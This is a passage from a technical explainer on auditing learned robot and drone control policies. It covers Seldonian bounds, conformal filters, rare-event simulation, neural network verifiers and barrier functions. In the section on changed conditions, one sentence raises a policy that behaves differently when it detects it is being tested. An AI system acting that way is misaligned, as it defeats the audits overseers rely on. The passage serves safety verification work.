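The choice of bound matters a great deal when violations are rare. Thomas and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality and Student's t-test as standard tools. For outcomes of 0 or 1, Hoeffding's inequality adds $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$ to the observed rate. After 3,000 clean trips, this gives a bound of 2.2%, more than 20 times the exact figure of 0.1%. The t-test gives a bound of exactly zero, which is too low, because its margin is proportional to the spread of the results and 3,000 zeros have no spread. Thomas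 and colleagues call algorithms "quasi-Seldonian" if they rely on reasonable but false assumptions, such as approximate normality.

A Seldonian algorithm must be able to return "no solution found" because there may be too little data to support any model, or the user may have asked for something impossible. An earlier version of the work, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), points out that an algorithm that always returns "no solution found" qualifies as Seldonian, so meeting the definition does not show that an algorithm is useful. When no solution is found, the paper suggests falling back on whatever system was already in use. A delivery company could keep last month's policy, but the guarantee does not cover that policy, and some applications have no existing system.

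Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on records of 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting university grades from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The gap was about 0.3 points on a four-point scale, according to UMass' *AI Safety*, a plain-language account by the same researchers. The Seldonian versions had to keep the gap within 0.05 with roughly 95% confidence, and they did so without returning "no solution found". In a second experiment, the algorithms predicted whether a student's grade would exceed 3.0, under five definitions of fairness. Only the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms reliably enforced all five. Two existing methods designed for fairness each failed on at least one.

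The experiment closest to the delivery robot tested a policy for setting insulin doses before meals for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. The constraint was that a new policy must not make low blood sugar more prevalent than it was under the existing one. A comparison algorithm maximised a reward that penalised low blood sugar, but often proposed policies that made it more prevalent. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements from one to five months of data. By the $3/n$ rule, 200 trials without a failure put its failure rate below about 1.5%.

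The constraint behind this guarantee compares the new policy with the old one, so if the old policy was dangerous, the new one may be equally dangerous. The user also has to recognise undesirable behaviour in a record of what happened, and Thomas and colleagues say that their framework does not address behaviour the user never considered. It would not have protected the bus passengers in Tallinn if nobody had thought of them.

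Other researchers have since applied the method to language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) uses the same split, the same kind of upper bound and the same option of returning nothing.

### Conformal calibration

A Seldonian test accepts or rejects a whole policy. An auditor may instead want to add a safety filter to a policy that somebody else trained. Such a filter might stop the robot when a detector's danger score for the situation reaches a threshold. Conformal calibration chooses that threshold so that the filter misses at most, say, 5% of unsafe situations on average.

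1. The auditor collects 99 unsafe situations that played no part in building the detector.
2. The detector scores each of them.
3. The auditor sorts the scores and multiplies the permitted miss rate by the number of cases plus one, which gives 0.05 × 100 = 5.
4. The fifth-smallest score becomes the threshold, and the filter stops the robot whenever a new score is at or above it.

This works because the next unsafe situation can be ranked by score along with the 99. If all 100 are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The filter misses the new situation only if its score is below the fifth-smallest of the others, that is, if it has one of the five lowest ranks. The chance of that is 5%, or less if scores can tie. The same holds for a useless detector, but it raises more false alarms, which the guarantee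 does not limit.

The method needs at least 19 unsafe cases at a 5% level and at least 999 at 0.1%. With fewer, the only threshold that satisfies the guarantee is one that stops the robot every time. Real near-collisions are scarce, so developers may be tempted to stage or simulate them, but those cases may not be exchangeable with the ones on the street.

The 5% is an average over possible sets of 99 cases as well as over future situations, but an auditor has only one set. With continuous scores, about one set in 20 produces a filter that misses more than 9% of unsafe situations. An auditor who wants 95% confidence that this particular filter misses no more than 5% must use the second-smallest score as the threshold, which causes more false alarms. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes this as the main difference between its guarantees and Seldonian ones, which hold with high probability.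 High-probability bounds are more conservative and protect better against bad outcomes, but the paper concludes that neither type is strictly better. It adds that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but cannot regulate one that a third party has already trained.

The average also covers all types of hazard, so a filter can meet its 5% level while missing every instance of an uncommon one.

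### Rare-event simulation

Rare-event simulation needs fewer runs because it makes dangerous situations more common and corrects for this afterwards. If a child runs into the robot's path on one trip in 10,000, and the robot hits the child in a tenth of those cases, the collision rate is one in 100,000. A tester would need about 10 million ordinary trips to see 100 collisions.

With importance sampling, the tester puts a running child into half of the simulated trips and weights each of these trips by 0.0002, the child's real frequency (0.0001) divided by the simulated one (0.5). Of 2,000 trips, about 1,000 include a child, and about 100 of those end in a collision. The estimate is $100\times0.0002/2{,}000=0.00001$, which is correct, and its statistical error is only about 10%. The comparison algorithm in the insulin experiment used the same reweighting to judge new policies from an old policy's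 data.

The other 1,000 trips contain no running child. If none of them ends in a collision, the tester can conclude only that the collision rate from other causes is below about 0.3%, a bound 300 times the estimated rate for collisions with running children. The method gives a precise estimate only for the danger the tester chose to make more common.

Another technique, multilevel splitting, divides the path to an accident into stages. The simulator saves each run in which the robot comes within two metres of a person and restarts many copies from that point. It saves the copies that come within half a metre, restarts those, and counts how many end in contact. If one in 100 of the runs that start each stage completes it, the collision rate over the three stages is one in a million, but the tester only has to measure events that happen once in a hundred tries. The method requires a simulator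 that can resume from a saved state with new random events, and a measure of danger that rises gradually before an accident. Distance is a poor measure when a child steps out from behind a parked van.

Both techniques depend on the probabilities built into the simulator. If children run out on one trip in 1,000, the true collision rate is ten times the estimate, and further simulation will not reveal the error. With importance sampling, the estimate also leaves out any way of colliding that the altered simulator never produces, and it may still look very stable. A search that looks for failures without tracking their likelihood can find faults but gives no violation rate.

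### A statistically verified drone

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) combine several of these ideas in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*. They trained networks to balance a pole on a moving cart and to fly a four-rotor drone. The constraints limited position, speed and tilt. A scenario consisted of a starting state, drawn at random from a defined region, and a sequence of disturbances.

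The method trains a policy on a small set of scenarios and then tests it on new ones. If the policy breaks a constraint or falls too far short of its promised return, the method adds the failed scenarios to the training set and resumes training. The next test uses only new scenarios, so a scenario used to train a policy never counts as evidence for it. When a policy passes, the method enlarges the region of starting states, then trains and tests again.

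Curcio and colleagues required 99% confidence that at most 1% of scenarios lead to a failure. By the formula at the start of this section, with 0.01 in place of 0.05, that takes 459 clean runs. They tested four versions of SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in the same way. The violation rates in simulation were:

| Method | Cart, original region | Cart, enlarged region | Drone, original region | Drone, enlarged region |
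|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curcio and colleagues | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SAC | 13.66% | 20.20% | 8.58% | 18.69% |
| SAC-Lyapunov | 2.57% | 7.20% | 5.26% | 14.95% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 2.55% | 7.06% | 47.62% | 54.05% |
| SAC-Residual | 4.97% | 8.35% | 14.60% | 40.65% |

The four SAC versions had converged to similar returns in training, so nobody could have predicted from the returns that one of them would violate the drone's constraints in half of all scenarios.

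The enlarged regions were 6.14 times the size of the original one for the cart and 224.04 times for the drone. The original regions came from a mathematical proof about a simplified linear model. If both figures are ratios of volume, the quantity the method tries to maximise, then each region became about 57% wider per dimension, and the drone's figure is larger because its state has twelve dimensions while the cart's has four.

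A measured violation rate of 0% is still compatible with a true rate of almost 1%. At that rate, a drone that made 100 flights a day would break a constraint almost once a day on average. The 99% confidence also applies only to a single test. An unsafe policy has up to a 1% chance of passing each round of testing, so over 20 such rounds the chance that at least one unsafe policy passes can reach 18%.

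The final policies also worked on real hardware. The physical cart recovered from three starting positions, with and without a powerful fan blowing on it. On the real drone, the conventional controller failed in the fan's wind, while the learned policies completed the course. These tests are encouraging but few. Six runs without a violation, one for each combination of starting position and fan setting, would only show that the cart's violation rate is below 39%.

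### Changed conditions and dependent runs

Curcio and colleagues also examined the policies from the first round of training, which had passed the statistical test on the original, smaller region. One of the two cart policies failed to stabilise. Neither drone policy completed its course in the drone manufacturer's more detailed simulator, and one crashed. The paper concludes that a large verified region is essential for moving a policy to new conditions. The failures also show that a certificate with 99% confidence in one simulator may not hold in another simulator of the same machine.

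An auditor can sometimes calculate how much a change of conditions could raise the violation rate. If no situation is more than ten times as common on the street as in the test, the violation rate on the street is at most ten times the rate in the test, so a bound of 0.1% for the test becomes 1% for the street. But this reasoning gives no limit for situations absent from the test, such as snow in a summer trial, or for a policy that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

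Once the filter from the conformal example is part of the closed loop, it changes the situations the robot encounters. The robot waits in places where it used to drive on, and people walk around it, so the next unsafe situation may not resemble the 99 used to set the threshold. The auditor would have to collect new cases with the filter switched on.

Dependence between runs also weakens the evidence, and it is easy to miss in a log. Suppose a robot makes 3,000 clean trips over 30 days, and whether it fails depends entirely on the day's weather. The auditor then has only 30 independent observations and can only rule out failure on more than 9.5% of days. Similarly, 99 video frames from three near-misses are closer to three calibration cases than to 99. Even a simulator can produce dependent runs if it reuses a few street layouts or random seeds, so an audit report should state how many different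 streets, days and pedestrians its trips sampled.

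## Proving that a network never picks a forbidden action

A proof can bring the bound on a robot's violation rate to zero if the question is narrow enough, but no number of trips without a violation can.

Suppose the delivery robot's policy reads 20 lidar distances, scores four actions (forward, left, right and brake) and takes the highest-scoring one. A person stands one metre ahead, and each distance may be wrong by up to five centimetres. The auditor wants to know whether any combination of errors would make the robot drive forward. There are infinitely many combinations, so the auditor can't test them all.

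To state the question exactly, the auditor defines a set $X$ of inputs and a set $Y$ of forbidden outputs, and asks whether the network $f$ satisfies

$$f(x)\notin Y \quad\text{for every } x\in X .$$

Here $X$ contains all readings within five centimetres of the expected ones, and $Y$ contains all outputs in which "forward" has the highest score. Marzari and colleagues call this step-wise verification, because it covers a single decision and not what happens afterwards. The check doesn't involve the environment, so any neural network verifier can run it on a policy.

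Such programs, called verifiers, usually search for a violation. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* that the verifier checks whether any input meets the conditions on $X$ and produces an output that breaks the requirement. If such an input exists, it is a counterexample that disproves the property, and anyone can check it by running the network on it. If none exists, the property holds everywhere in $X$.

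A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property instead of returning "unknown". An auditor can work with an incomplete verifier, because an "unknown" result misleads nobody, but an unsound one can certify a dangerous policy. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes an unsound tool, SobolBox. It searches for the network's most extreme outputs and reports that the property holds if none of the outputs it finds violates it. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound", since the search may miss the worst input.

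### A network with two neurons

Most verifiers work best on networks built from ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. Consider a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and the output

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1).$$

The auditor wants to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which calculates the range of each quantity in turn. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so each neuron outputs a value between 0 and 1, and $y$ lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to show whether $y$ can exceed 1.5, because the method doesn't account for the fact that the two neurons can't both output 1 at once.

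Splitting the problem into cases recovers that fact. If $x_1$ is at least as large as $x_2$, the second neuron outputs 0 and $y=x_1-x_2$, which is at most 1. If $x_2$ is larger, the same argument applies with the inputs swapped. These cases cover every input, so $y$ never exceeds 1 and the property holds.

In this example, one comparison settled both neurons. In general, every neuron whose input could be either positive or negative doubles the number of cases. Ten such neurons give 1,024 cases, and 300 give about $2\times10^{90}$. Many of these cases are impossible, and a good verifier skips most of the others, but no known method skips enough to make checking practical for every network.

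A logic puzzle called 3-SAT shows why. Given a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause is true. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of test problems made by turning these puzzles into networks with one neuron per clause and two per variable. One way to build such a network is as follows.

1. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false.
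2. The clause "a or b or not c" becomes the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(c-a-b)$. It outputs 1 if the clause is false, which happens only when $a=b=0$ and $c=1$, and 0 for every other choice of true and false.
3. Two neurons per variable compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2a-1)$, which is zero only if $a$ is exactly 0 or 1.
4. One output adds up the clause neurons and the other adds up the results of step 3. The forbidden set $Y$ is the case where both are zero.

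An input reaches $Y$ exactly when it solves the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and so every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. This makes verification NP-hard, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves NP-hard problems quickly in all cases. Marzari and colleagues credit the result for neural networks to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). The result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out a quick proof for a particular robot.

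### How verifiers skip most of the cases

Katz and colleagues' paper introduced a solver, also called Reluplex, that extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Apart from its ReLUs, a network consists of weighted sums, which linear programming handles easily, as *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) points out. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), the solver temporarily allows a ReLU's output to be inconsistent with its input, repairs these inconsistencies as it goes, and splits a neuron into its "on" and "off" cases only when it has to. *DeepSafe* (2017) describes the method as sound and complete, and says it can often disregard many of the ReLUs. Researchers could use it to verify networks about ten times larger than before.

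The leading verifiers now rely on bound propagation, which replaces each ReLU with two straight lines, one that is never below it and one that is never above it. For an input $z$ between −1 and 1, the upper line is $(z+1)/2$. In the two-neuron network this gives

$$y\le\frac{x_1-x_2+1}{2}+\frac{x_2-x_1+1}{2}=1 .$$

The inputs cancel, which proves the property without splitting. Intervals failed on the same network because they record only how large each neuron's output can be, while the lines also record how that output depends on the inputs.

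The lower line can have any slope from 0 to 1, and the slope affects how tight the bound is. With slopes of 1 and 0 for the two neurons, the bound is $y\ge x_1-x_2$, which can be as low as −1. With equal slopes, the inputs cancel again and the bound is $y\ge0$. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes to tighten the bounds.

If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier uses branch and bound. It splits the input region or a neuron into two cases, recalculates the bounds for each, discards every case that now passes, and splits the rest again. α,β-CROWN includes the condition that defines each split, such as "this neuron is off", in its bounds, and runs most of its calculations on graphics processors. Bound propagation alone is sound but incomplete. Marzari and colleagues note that some of these methods are complete only if they split exhaustively or use a linear programming solver.

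### The ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks

The best-known test case for these methods is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. A prototype uses 45 neural networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Each network takes five inputs: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and one each for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

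Researchers wrote ten properties for these networks. One requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Its set $X$ contains encounters at many distances and speeds, so a proof of this property covers many more situations than a proof about small errors in one sensor reading. The standard test checks four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 checks.

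The original verification took between seconds and days per question, and some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 questions with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47. A deliberately minimal tool, which looks for a counterexample and then tries bound propagation without splitting, settled 92 of the questions, about half.

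Each of the 47 failures is a combination of five numbers that breaks a property, not a collision, and some of the properties restrict a score rather than the advice itself. Likewise, the 139 proofs show that the networks' immediate response has the required form in every encounter covered, but not that the aircraft stay apart.

### How large a network can be

The competition, VNN-COMP, has taken place every year since 2020. In July 2026 its main track had 3,373 questions, and α,β-CROWN came first by settling 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and the judges found no wrong answers.

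These are α,β-CROWN's results on five groups of questions:

| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Indoor object recognition (MetaRoom) | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 905,000 to 1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
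| Image classification (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The tools proved every property tested on the largest network but none on the much smaller traffic sign networks, so a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. When an image can change only slightly, most neurons stay on or stay off throughout. Few then need to be split into separate on and off cases, even in a network with millions of neurons. With a wider range of inputs, more neurons could be either on or off.

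How much a proof shows also depends on the range of inputs it covers. The MetaRoom questions test whether a network still recognises an object after the camera moves slightly. Ladner and colleagues give a hundredth of a millimetre and 0.00025 degrees as examples of the movements covered, but a delivery robot's camera moves much further whenever a wheel hits a crack. So although large networks can be verified, an auditor should check the size of the input set $X$ before giving weight to the size of the network $f$.

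Proofs can be hard to obtain even for networks trained to make them easier. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six image classifiers with such a method and ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about them. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, the tool failed to settle 2,994. The 2026 competition used 60 questions from this set, chosen to include many hard ones, and the best tool settled 38 of them.

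Some developers shrink the policy instead. Mandal and colleagues trained a controller to dock one spacecraft with another. To keep verification times reasonable, they cut each of its two hidden layers from 256 neurons to 20 and replaced its smooth activation functions with ReLUs. They also had to rewrite the safety rule, which limits the spacecraft's speed according to its distance from the target. Calculating speed and distance involves square roots, but the verifier accepted only functions made of straight-line pieces. They therefore approximated both using 400 directions, so that any state satisfying the rewritten rule also satisfies the original. An auditor who receives a finished policy can rewrite the rule in this way, but can't shrink the network, because that would create a different policy.

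### Listing every unsafe input

A counterexample is one unsafe input, and a developer who corrects it may leave thousands of others. Enumeration is the search for every unsafe input, meaning the complete part of $X$ that leads to $Y$. A developer could use this set to collect more training data where the policy fails, and an auditor could use it to estimate how often the robot would be in such situations.

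Marzari and colleagues report that exact enumeration is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. In the puzzle network, the unsafe inputs are the puzzle's solutions, so listing them all would also count them. Computer scientists believe that counting solutions is much harder than finding one.

Approximation can save a lot of time. On VCAS, a set of aircraft collision avoidance networks, an exact method took 6,352 seconds. The probabilistic method RF-ProVe took 0.3 seconds to find 90.5% of the unsafe region, with an error of 0.06%. Another method, PREMAP, took 12.8 seconds to find 90.8% without error. On a harder task, Dubin's rejoin, PREMAP took 656 seconds to find 78.7%, while RF-ProVe took 66 seconds to find 90.1%, with an error of 0.3%.

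A map that covers 90.5% of the unsafe region is useful for debugging, but it misses nearly a tenth of that region, so an auditor can't conclude that the unmarked inputs are safe. That conclusion requires a map that marks every unsafe input, even if it also marks some safe ones. Methods for producing such maps exist, but Marzari and colleagues say that they scale poorly to large policies.

### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

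Many verification methods treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers round their results, so a proved property can fail when the network runs. For example, a network's first layer might add 100,000,000 to its input and its second layer subtract it again. In exact arithmetic the output equals the input, so a verifier can prove that inputs between 1 and 2 always produce an output of at least 1. But in standard 32-bit arithmetic, representable numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so the first layer's result rounds to 100,000,000 and the network outputs 0.

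Real networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, but small rounding errors matter when a property holds by a small margin. These errors also depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers, so they vary between machines. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another. They scored the competition twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, two tools swapped places, and the number of SobolBox's answers counted as wrong or unsupported rose from 55 to 437.

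In 2026 the organisers changed the rules so that a counterexample must lie exactly within $X$ and the judges calculate its output with one fixed version of the software. If the output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample gets full points, but the counterexample does not count against tools that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the new rules make the judging reproducible but do not settle such borderline cases for every machine.

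An auditor of a real robot can also require a margin. If the robot's computer can change a score by at most 0.001, the auditor can ask for a proof that "brake" beats "forward" by more than 0.002. The verifier can keep its own rounding from making a bound too tight by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers say that their verifier, which came third in 2026, is sound under floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors. They do not make the same claim for the graphics processors it can use for large networks.

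Verifiers can also contain programming errors. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, and 955 from a new tool whose developer blamed a last-minute bug. Even α,β-CROWN gave one, on a set of questions with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Wrong answers are easier to catch when the verifier reports a violation, since anyone can run the counterexample. When it reports that no violation exists, it usually provides no evidence that others can check.

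Some verifiers therefore also produce a proof that a separate program can check. These proofs can be very long, and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes a way to remove the steps that the conclusion doesn't need. This made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and 30% to 88% faster to check, but slowed verification itself by 7% to 20%. VNN-COMP's organisers hope to make such proofs compulsory eventually. Proofs would also help with audits, because the developer could run the computationally demanding search and the auditor would only need to trust the checker.

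### What a proof about one decision leaves out

A proof covers only the inputs in $X$. If the auditor describes people by the lidar readings of standing adults, the proof does not apply to someone kneeling. The proof also covers only the output described by $Y$. If the robot picks actions at random in proportion to their scores, it will still sometimes drive forward, even if the auditor has proved that "forward" never has the highest score.

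A policy with memory may respond differently to the same image depending on what came before, so the auditor must also consider every internal state that the robot's history could have produced. Marzari and colleagues explain that existing methods tend to include internal states that no real history could produce. The verifier may then report violations that can never happen, or fail to prove that a safe policy is safe.

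A robot can hit someone even if an auditor has proved that every decision it makes obeys the rule. Suppose the robot travels at two metres per second and needs two metres to stop, and the auditor proves that it never chooses "forward" when a person is within one metre. The robot can still drive forward at a distance of 1.1 metres, brake at every decision after that, and hit the person without breaking the rule. To choose a better distance, the auditor needs to know how the robot moves, so the audit has to consider the environment as well as the network.

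He et al. combined a proof about the network with a short simulation of the robot's movement. After training their navigation policies, they assumed an error of up to 0.01 in each input and calculated guaranteed bounds on the speed and turning rate the network could choose. They then simulated nine actions within these bounds and counted the state as safe if none led to a collision before the next decision. The paper makes clear that only the bounds are proved, because other actions within them might still cause a collision. The calculation took an average of 2.5 seconds per state, even though the networks' hidden layers had only 26 neurons each.

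The RCPO policy had the lowest average cost and was safe in 97.4% of the states it visited, compared with 99.1% for He and colleagues' own policy. They conclude that verification reveals risks that average cost misses. However, the share of safe states did not reliably predict collisions either. A policy trained without any constraint was safe in 98.4% of its states, more than the RCPO policy, but it collided in 15% of runs, compared with 4% for RCPO. One bad state is enough for a crash, and in the runs where the unconstrained policy crashed, about 85% of its states still passed the check.

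The same gap appeared when He and colleagues ran their policy on a physical robot for 500 trials. The share of safe states was almost the same as in simulation, at 99.2%, but the collision rate rose from 1.7% to 8.0%.

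## Proving that a system stays safe over time

A rule against driving forward within one metre of a person applies too late if the robot needs two metres to stop. Small errors can also add up. Even if an auditor proves that no single decision moves the robot more than a centimetre towards the kerb, the robot can still be a metre off course after 100 decisions.

Engineers describe this problem with two sets of states. The failure set contains the states that violate the constraint. The backward reachable tube contains every state from which the system can no longer avoid the failure set.

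Consider a car that is $d$ metres from a wall, moves at speed $v$ and can brake at up to $b$. It needs $v^2/(2b)$ metres to stop. At 20 m/s with brakes of 5 m/s², that is 40 metres. If the wall is 30 metres ahead, the car is in the tube, and it will hit the wall at 10 m/s even if it brakes at once. The failure set is $d<0$, and the tube is

$$d<\frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

The failure set is part of the tube, so a car that never enters the tube never crashes. But a bad policy can still crash a car that starts outside the tube, because the tube's definition assumes the best possible driving. An auditor therefore has to show that this policy keeps the car out of the tube from every permitted starting state.

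### Pushing a set of states forward

Reachability analysis follows all possible runs at once.

1. It starts with the set of states in which a run may begin.
2. A network verifier calculates bounds on the actions that the policy could choose in that set.
3. The analysis calculates a new set that contains every state to which those actions could lead.
4. If the new set doesn't touch the failure set, the analysis repeats steps 2 and 3 from there.

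The calculated sets are usually larger than the true ones, and the excess can grow quickly. Suppose the robot starts within one metre of the middle of the pavement, and every second its policy corrects half of its offset $y$. The new offset is $y-y/2$, so after one second it is at most half a metre. Interval arithmetic treats $y$ and $y/2$ as unrelated, so it gives a limit of 1.5 metres. After ten seconds the robot is within a millimetre of the middle, but the calculated limit is 58 metres.

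Linear bounds avoid this error, but they still fit each neuron loosely, and every step starts from the enlarged set that the previous step produced. Marzari and colleagues note that the results therefore become more conservative as the time horizon grows. Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces helps, but dividing each of four state variables into ten intervals already gives 10,000 pieces.

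A proof that covers ten seconds also doesn't show that the system is safe after that. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, point out that a cruise control has to be safe however long the trip is, while such analyses often cover only seconds. One can prove safety for all time by finding a set of safe states that the system never leaves, called an invariant set. In the pavement example, every offset within one metre leads to another offset within one metre, so one step of exact calculation proves that a robot that starts in this range stays there forever. The interval calculation can't prove this, because its limit of 1.5 metres lies outside the original set.

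Mandal and colleagues tried several kinds of reachability analysis on their spacecraft docking controller, and all failed. In one attempt they divided the state space into cells and drew an arrow from one cell to another if any state in the first could lead to the second. A route along these arrows may not match any real flight, because the state reached in a cell may differ from the state that leads to the next cell. Every cell had a route out of the region under study, and dividing the cells further did not solve the problem.

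Grouping states works better on some problems with discrete states. In *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022) group together states for which a set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether there are at least three blocks on the table, has the same answers. They link one group to another only if the policy would choose an action that leads from a state in the first to a state in the second. If no route connects a starting group to an unsafe one, the policy is safe. If there is a route, the policy may still be safe, because the route may not match any path the policy can actually take.

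They tested the method on small policies with two hidden layers of at most 64 neurons each. In a block-stacking task, they proved every starting group safe once the questions captured everything except the cost of moves. In a sliding-tile puzzle, they proved 4,839 of 4,900 starting groups safe. Listing every reachable state ran out of memory on both tasks, and a search for unsafe paths of increasing length got no further than seven steps in 12 hours.

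On a small racing task, however, the method proved nothing until the questions distinguished every state, and listing the states took less than a second. The researchers also had to supply the questions. But analysing the environment with a fixed policy was sometimes faster than analysing it without one, because a fixed policy reaches fewer states.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function proves that a set is invariant without following any runs. It assigns a number $h(x)$ to each state $x$, and the states with $h(x)\ge0$ form the proposed safe set, which must not overlap the failure set. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, consider systems that change at the rate $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$, where $u$ is the action. Everywhere in the safe set, a barrier function must satisfy

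$$\max_u\ \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)\ \ge\ -\alpha\big(h(x)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The left side is the fastest rate at which any available action can make $h$ rise. The condition says that some action keeps $h$ from falling too quickly, and that at the edge of the set, where $h=0$, some action keeps it from falling at all.

The simplest choice is $\alpha(h)=kh$ for a positive constant $k$. If the system always takes an action that satisfies the condition, then $\dot h\ge-kh$, and therefore

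$$h(x(t))\ \ge\ h(x(0))\,e^{-kt}\ \ge\ 0 .$$

The value of $h$ can shrink towards zero but can't pass it, so a system that starts in the safe set stays there.

For the car, a suitable barrier function is $h=d-v^2/(2b)$, the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. If the car accelerates at $a$, with negative values for braking, then $\dot h=-v(1+a/b)$. With $k=0.5$ per second, a car at 20 m/s faces these limits:

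| Distance to the wall | $h$ | What the condition requires |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 m | no acceleration |
| 60 m | 20 m | braking at 2.5 m/s² or more |
| 40 m | 0 m | full braking at 5 m/s² |

The condition guarantees that a safe action exists, but the policy may choose a different one. To prove that a particular policy is safe, an auditor has to put the policy's action into the inequality instead of the best action. As Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, such a proof must show that the safe set contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the system never leaves this set while the policy controls it.

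Finding $h$ by hand for a complicated machine is difficult, so researchers often train a neural network to represent it. Training penalises violations of the conditions at sampled states, so the conditions may fail between or beyond the samples. Suppose a network trained on speeds of up to 20 m/s learns $h=d-2v$. This function correctly requires 40 metres at 20 m/s, but at 30 m/s it requires only 60 metres when the car needs 90.

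Checking the inequality finds this error. Under full braking, the learned $h$ changes at the rate $10-v$, so at the edge of the set it falls whenever the car is faster than 10 m/s. But the check also rejects the function at speeds between 10 and 20 m/s, where every state in the set leaves enough room to stop. A failed certificate therefore shows that the proof is wrong, but the system may still be safe.

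Checking a learned barrier is harder than checking a policy's output, because the inequality involves the network's slope as well as its value. Vertovec and colleagues call this step the main computational bottleneck. They compute linear bounds on the slope, combine them with bounds on the dynamics, and divide the state space further wherever the combined bounds are too loose. This let them verify larger networks than earlier methods based on general-purpose logic solvers could.

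A ReLU network has no defined slope where a neuron switches on or off, but it is made of linear pieces. Ren and colleagues use this to prove that the safe set is invariant exactly when, on every piece that the set's edge crosses, the system's motion there does not reduce $h$. Because the test is exact, it can also show that a certificate is wrong, which they say no earlier method for these networks could do.

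Mandal and colleagues succeeded with a related certificate after reachability had failed. They trained the docking controller together with a second network, $V$, whose value must start at or below a level $\beta$, exceed $\beta$ in every unsafe state, and fall by at least $\varepsilon$ at each step until the spacecraft docks. Because $V$ starts at or below $\beta$ and only falls, the spacecraft can't enter an unsafe state. $V$ also has a minimum, so it can't fall forever, and the spacecraft must eventually dock. A verifier checked these conditions, and the researchers added every counterexample it found to the training data and retrained until it found none. Marzari and colleagues conclude that learned certificates change what has to be verified but don't eliminate the work of verification.

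### Proving a filter safe and letting the policy propose

An auditor can avoid most of this work if a simple component can override the policy. Suppose the car's policy makes a decision once a second. At 20 m/s, the car needs 40 metres to stop if it brakes now, 60 if it coasts for a second first, and 85 if it accelerates at 5 m/s² for a second first. A safety filter can let the policy coast or accelerate only when there is enough room to stop afterwards, and apply the brakes otherwise.

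If the car has enough room to stop now, every action that the filter permits leaves it with enough room at the next decision, so it always has enough. This proof doesn't depend on the network, so it holds however large the network is and remains valid if the developer replaces it.

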